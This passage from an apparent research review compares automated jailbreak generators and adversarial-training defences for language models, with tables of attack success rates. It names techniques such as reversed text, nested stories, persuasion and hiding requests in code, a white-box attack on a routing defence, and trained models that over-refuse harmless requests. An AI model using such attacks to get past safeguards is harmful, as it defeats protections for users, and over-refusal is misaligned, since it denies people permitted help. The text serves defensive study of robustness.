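Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise. It gives no reward to prompts containing very improbable token sequences, because the classifier sometimes gives nonsense a moderate harm score. This keeps the attacks readable but rules out most strings like those GCG finds.

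Stable-GFlowNet and the older GFlowNet both succeeded with more than 90% of 1,024 prompts. After grouping prompts with similar embeddings, Kwon and colleagues counted 134 distinct successful attacks for Stable-GFlowNet and about 18 for GFlowNet.

The difference may partly reflect more varied requests rather than more varied strategies. These attackers choose what to ask for as well as how to ask, and the request strongly affects an embedding. Some examples from Lee and colleagues are harmful instructions with no wrapper. Tava's attackers received fixed requests, so the spread in those experiments is closer to what defenders usually mean by different jailbreaks.

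### Does training on varied attacks help?

Early adversarial training often used a single kind of attack. In 2024, HarmBench introduced R2D2, which trains a model to refuse GCG strings while continually optimising those strings against the model as it changes. The resulting model resisted GCG well but gained less protection against attacks that use fluent language, such as PAIR and TAP.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a more varied set of attacks protects a model more broadly. They trained copies of the small Qwen model to refuse attacks from different methods, then attacked every copy with the other methods. One of the methods was Jailbreak-R1, an existing attacker trained with reinforcement learning against several models. The first column gives the number of distinct successful attacks each method found on the original model, and the other columns give attack success rates:

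| Attacks used in training | Distinct attacks | Older GFlowNet | Stable-GFlowNet | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.75% | 92.55% | 66.11% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 64.13% | 83.24% | 1.76% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 19.86% | 56.25% | 0.46% |
| Older GFlowNet | 18 | 4.69% | 22.53% | 0.33% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 0.03% | 0.75% | 0.23% |

The model trained on the older GFlowNet's attacks still failed against 22.53% of the new attacks, while the model trained on the new attacks failed against only 0.03% of the older ones. The new attacks therefore seem to cover most of what the older method finds, but not the other way round.

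Diversity itself may not have produced the better protection. The older GFlowNet found the fewest distinct attacks of the four methods, yet training on them protected the model against Stable-GFlowNet far better than training on attacks from Rainbow Teaming or Jailbreak-R1. The two GFlowNets probably generate similar prompts, so training on attacks from one would help protect against the other. The training sets also differed in quality, since only about 7% of Jailbreak-R1's prompts had worked on the original model.

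Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2B. The model trained on their two-stage attacker's prompts was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, and none of the models trained on other methods' prompts could withstand the two-stage attacker.

### One attack or a mixture

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training on one attack with training on several. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers retrained only the experts that successful jailbreaks activated unusually often, then adjusted the router so that jailbreaks followed the same routes as plain harmful requests.

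They used FlipAttack, which reverses text, DeepInception, which nests the request in stories, and a set of persuasive arguments. The table gives the share of attack prompts that drew a harmless response, along with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused:

| Model and training | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
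| OLMoE, no extra training | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| OLMoE, FlipAttack | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% |
| OLMoE, DeepInception | 38% | 100% | 16% | 12% |
| OLMoE, persuasion | 39% | 58% | 100% | 24% |
| OLMoE, mixture | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B, no extra training | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3 30B, FlipAttack | 100% | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen3 30B, DeepInception | 2% | 100% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3 30B, persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% | 16% |
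| Qwen3 30B, mixture | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

Training on one attack almost eliminated that attack, but protection against the other two was inconsistent. Across the table's 12 combinations of a model, a training attack and a different test attack, resistance rose in six and fell in six, which does not support Liang and colleagues' description of consistent improvements on unfamiliar attacks. Only two of the gains exceeded ten percentage points, both against DeepInception. The smaller changes could easily be chance, since the test used 100 requests.

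Training on the mixture gave nearly complete protection, but the mixture appears to have contained the same three attacks as the test. This result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to resist several known attacks at once, but weak evidence about unknown ones. The protection did carry over to a separate collection of requests, where OLMoE trained on the mixture gave harmless responses to between 87% and 99% of prompts made with the same three attacks.

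Liang and colleagues also found that ordinary training, which changes the whole model, can leave weaknesses in place. After this training, OLMoE responded harmlessly to at least 99% of the attacks it had trained on. When the researchers forced it to use the original model's routes while reading the prompt, the figure fell to 54–61%. The model had partly learned to send jailbreaks to safer experts without fixing the unsafe ones. With the more selective training, the figure stayed at 94% or higher.

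### Training on the parts of an attack

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, the 2025 study of defences trained on the operations that make up attacks, provides a better test of unfamiliar methods. The researchers identified 21 basic operations, such as translating or replacing words, in 13 jailbreak techniques. They trained models to explain which operations a prompt used and to work out the underlying request. They then used reinforcement learning, with a bonus for proposing operations not on the list.

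This is a kind of novelty reward for the defender. The model receives a higher reward for considering an unfamiliar disguise, provided its reasoning is sound, which encourages it to look beyond the examples it has seen.

Attacks made from unfamiliar operations rarely got past this defence. Without it, the same attacks succeeded at least 88% of the time against Qwen 2.5 7B on one set of requests. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* also tested training on operations drawn from different pairs and trios of attacks. Training on operations from an attack that nests requests in scenarios and another that hides them in code protected well against attacks left out of training, and better than training on operations from PAIR and FlipAttack.

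The paper suggests that protection carries over between attacks that share a deeper structure, even if they look different. A model trained on the catalogue card may recognise a request hidden in a computer program, because both attacks tell the model to complete a harmless-looking document. Training on reversed text may help less. If this is right, developers should consider the structure of training attacks as well as their number, but the paper proposed this explanation after the results were known.

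### Harmless requests and attackers who adapt

In the mixture-of-experts experiment, training on the mixture increased Qwen3's refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 5% to 24%. Ordinary training of the whole model produced refusal rates between 50% and 97%. Low attack success rates, such as the 0.03% for Stable-GFlowNet, are therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding refusal rates for harmless requests.

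Training on operations, however, reduced refusals of harmless but difficult requests from 15% to 8% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 12% to 7% on Llama 3.1 8B, with only a slight loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Learning to explain why a prompt is suspicious may also help a model recognise harmless prompts.

All the trained defenders in these experiments are fairly small open models. The two tests of GFlowNet attacks used models with about two billion parameters or fewer. A larger model might generalise better from the same attacks, or it might have weaknesses that a small attacker can't find.

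Tests of a trained model also rarely use attacks that take its training into account. Liang and colleagues did build one white-box attack to get around their defence. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary training and 12% after the selective training. That is encouraging, but it is one attack on one small model, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against three other defences trained on known attacks.

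Attacks that adapt over a whole conversation were harder to resist. Against X-Teaming, a conversational version of the selective training raised the share of harmless outcomes from 20% to between 45% and 55%, so about half of the attacks still succeeded.
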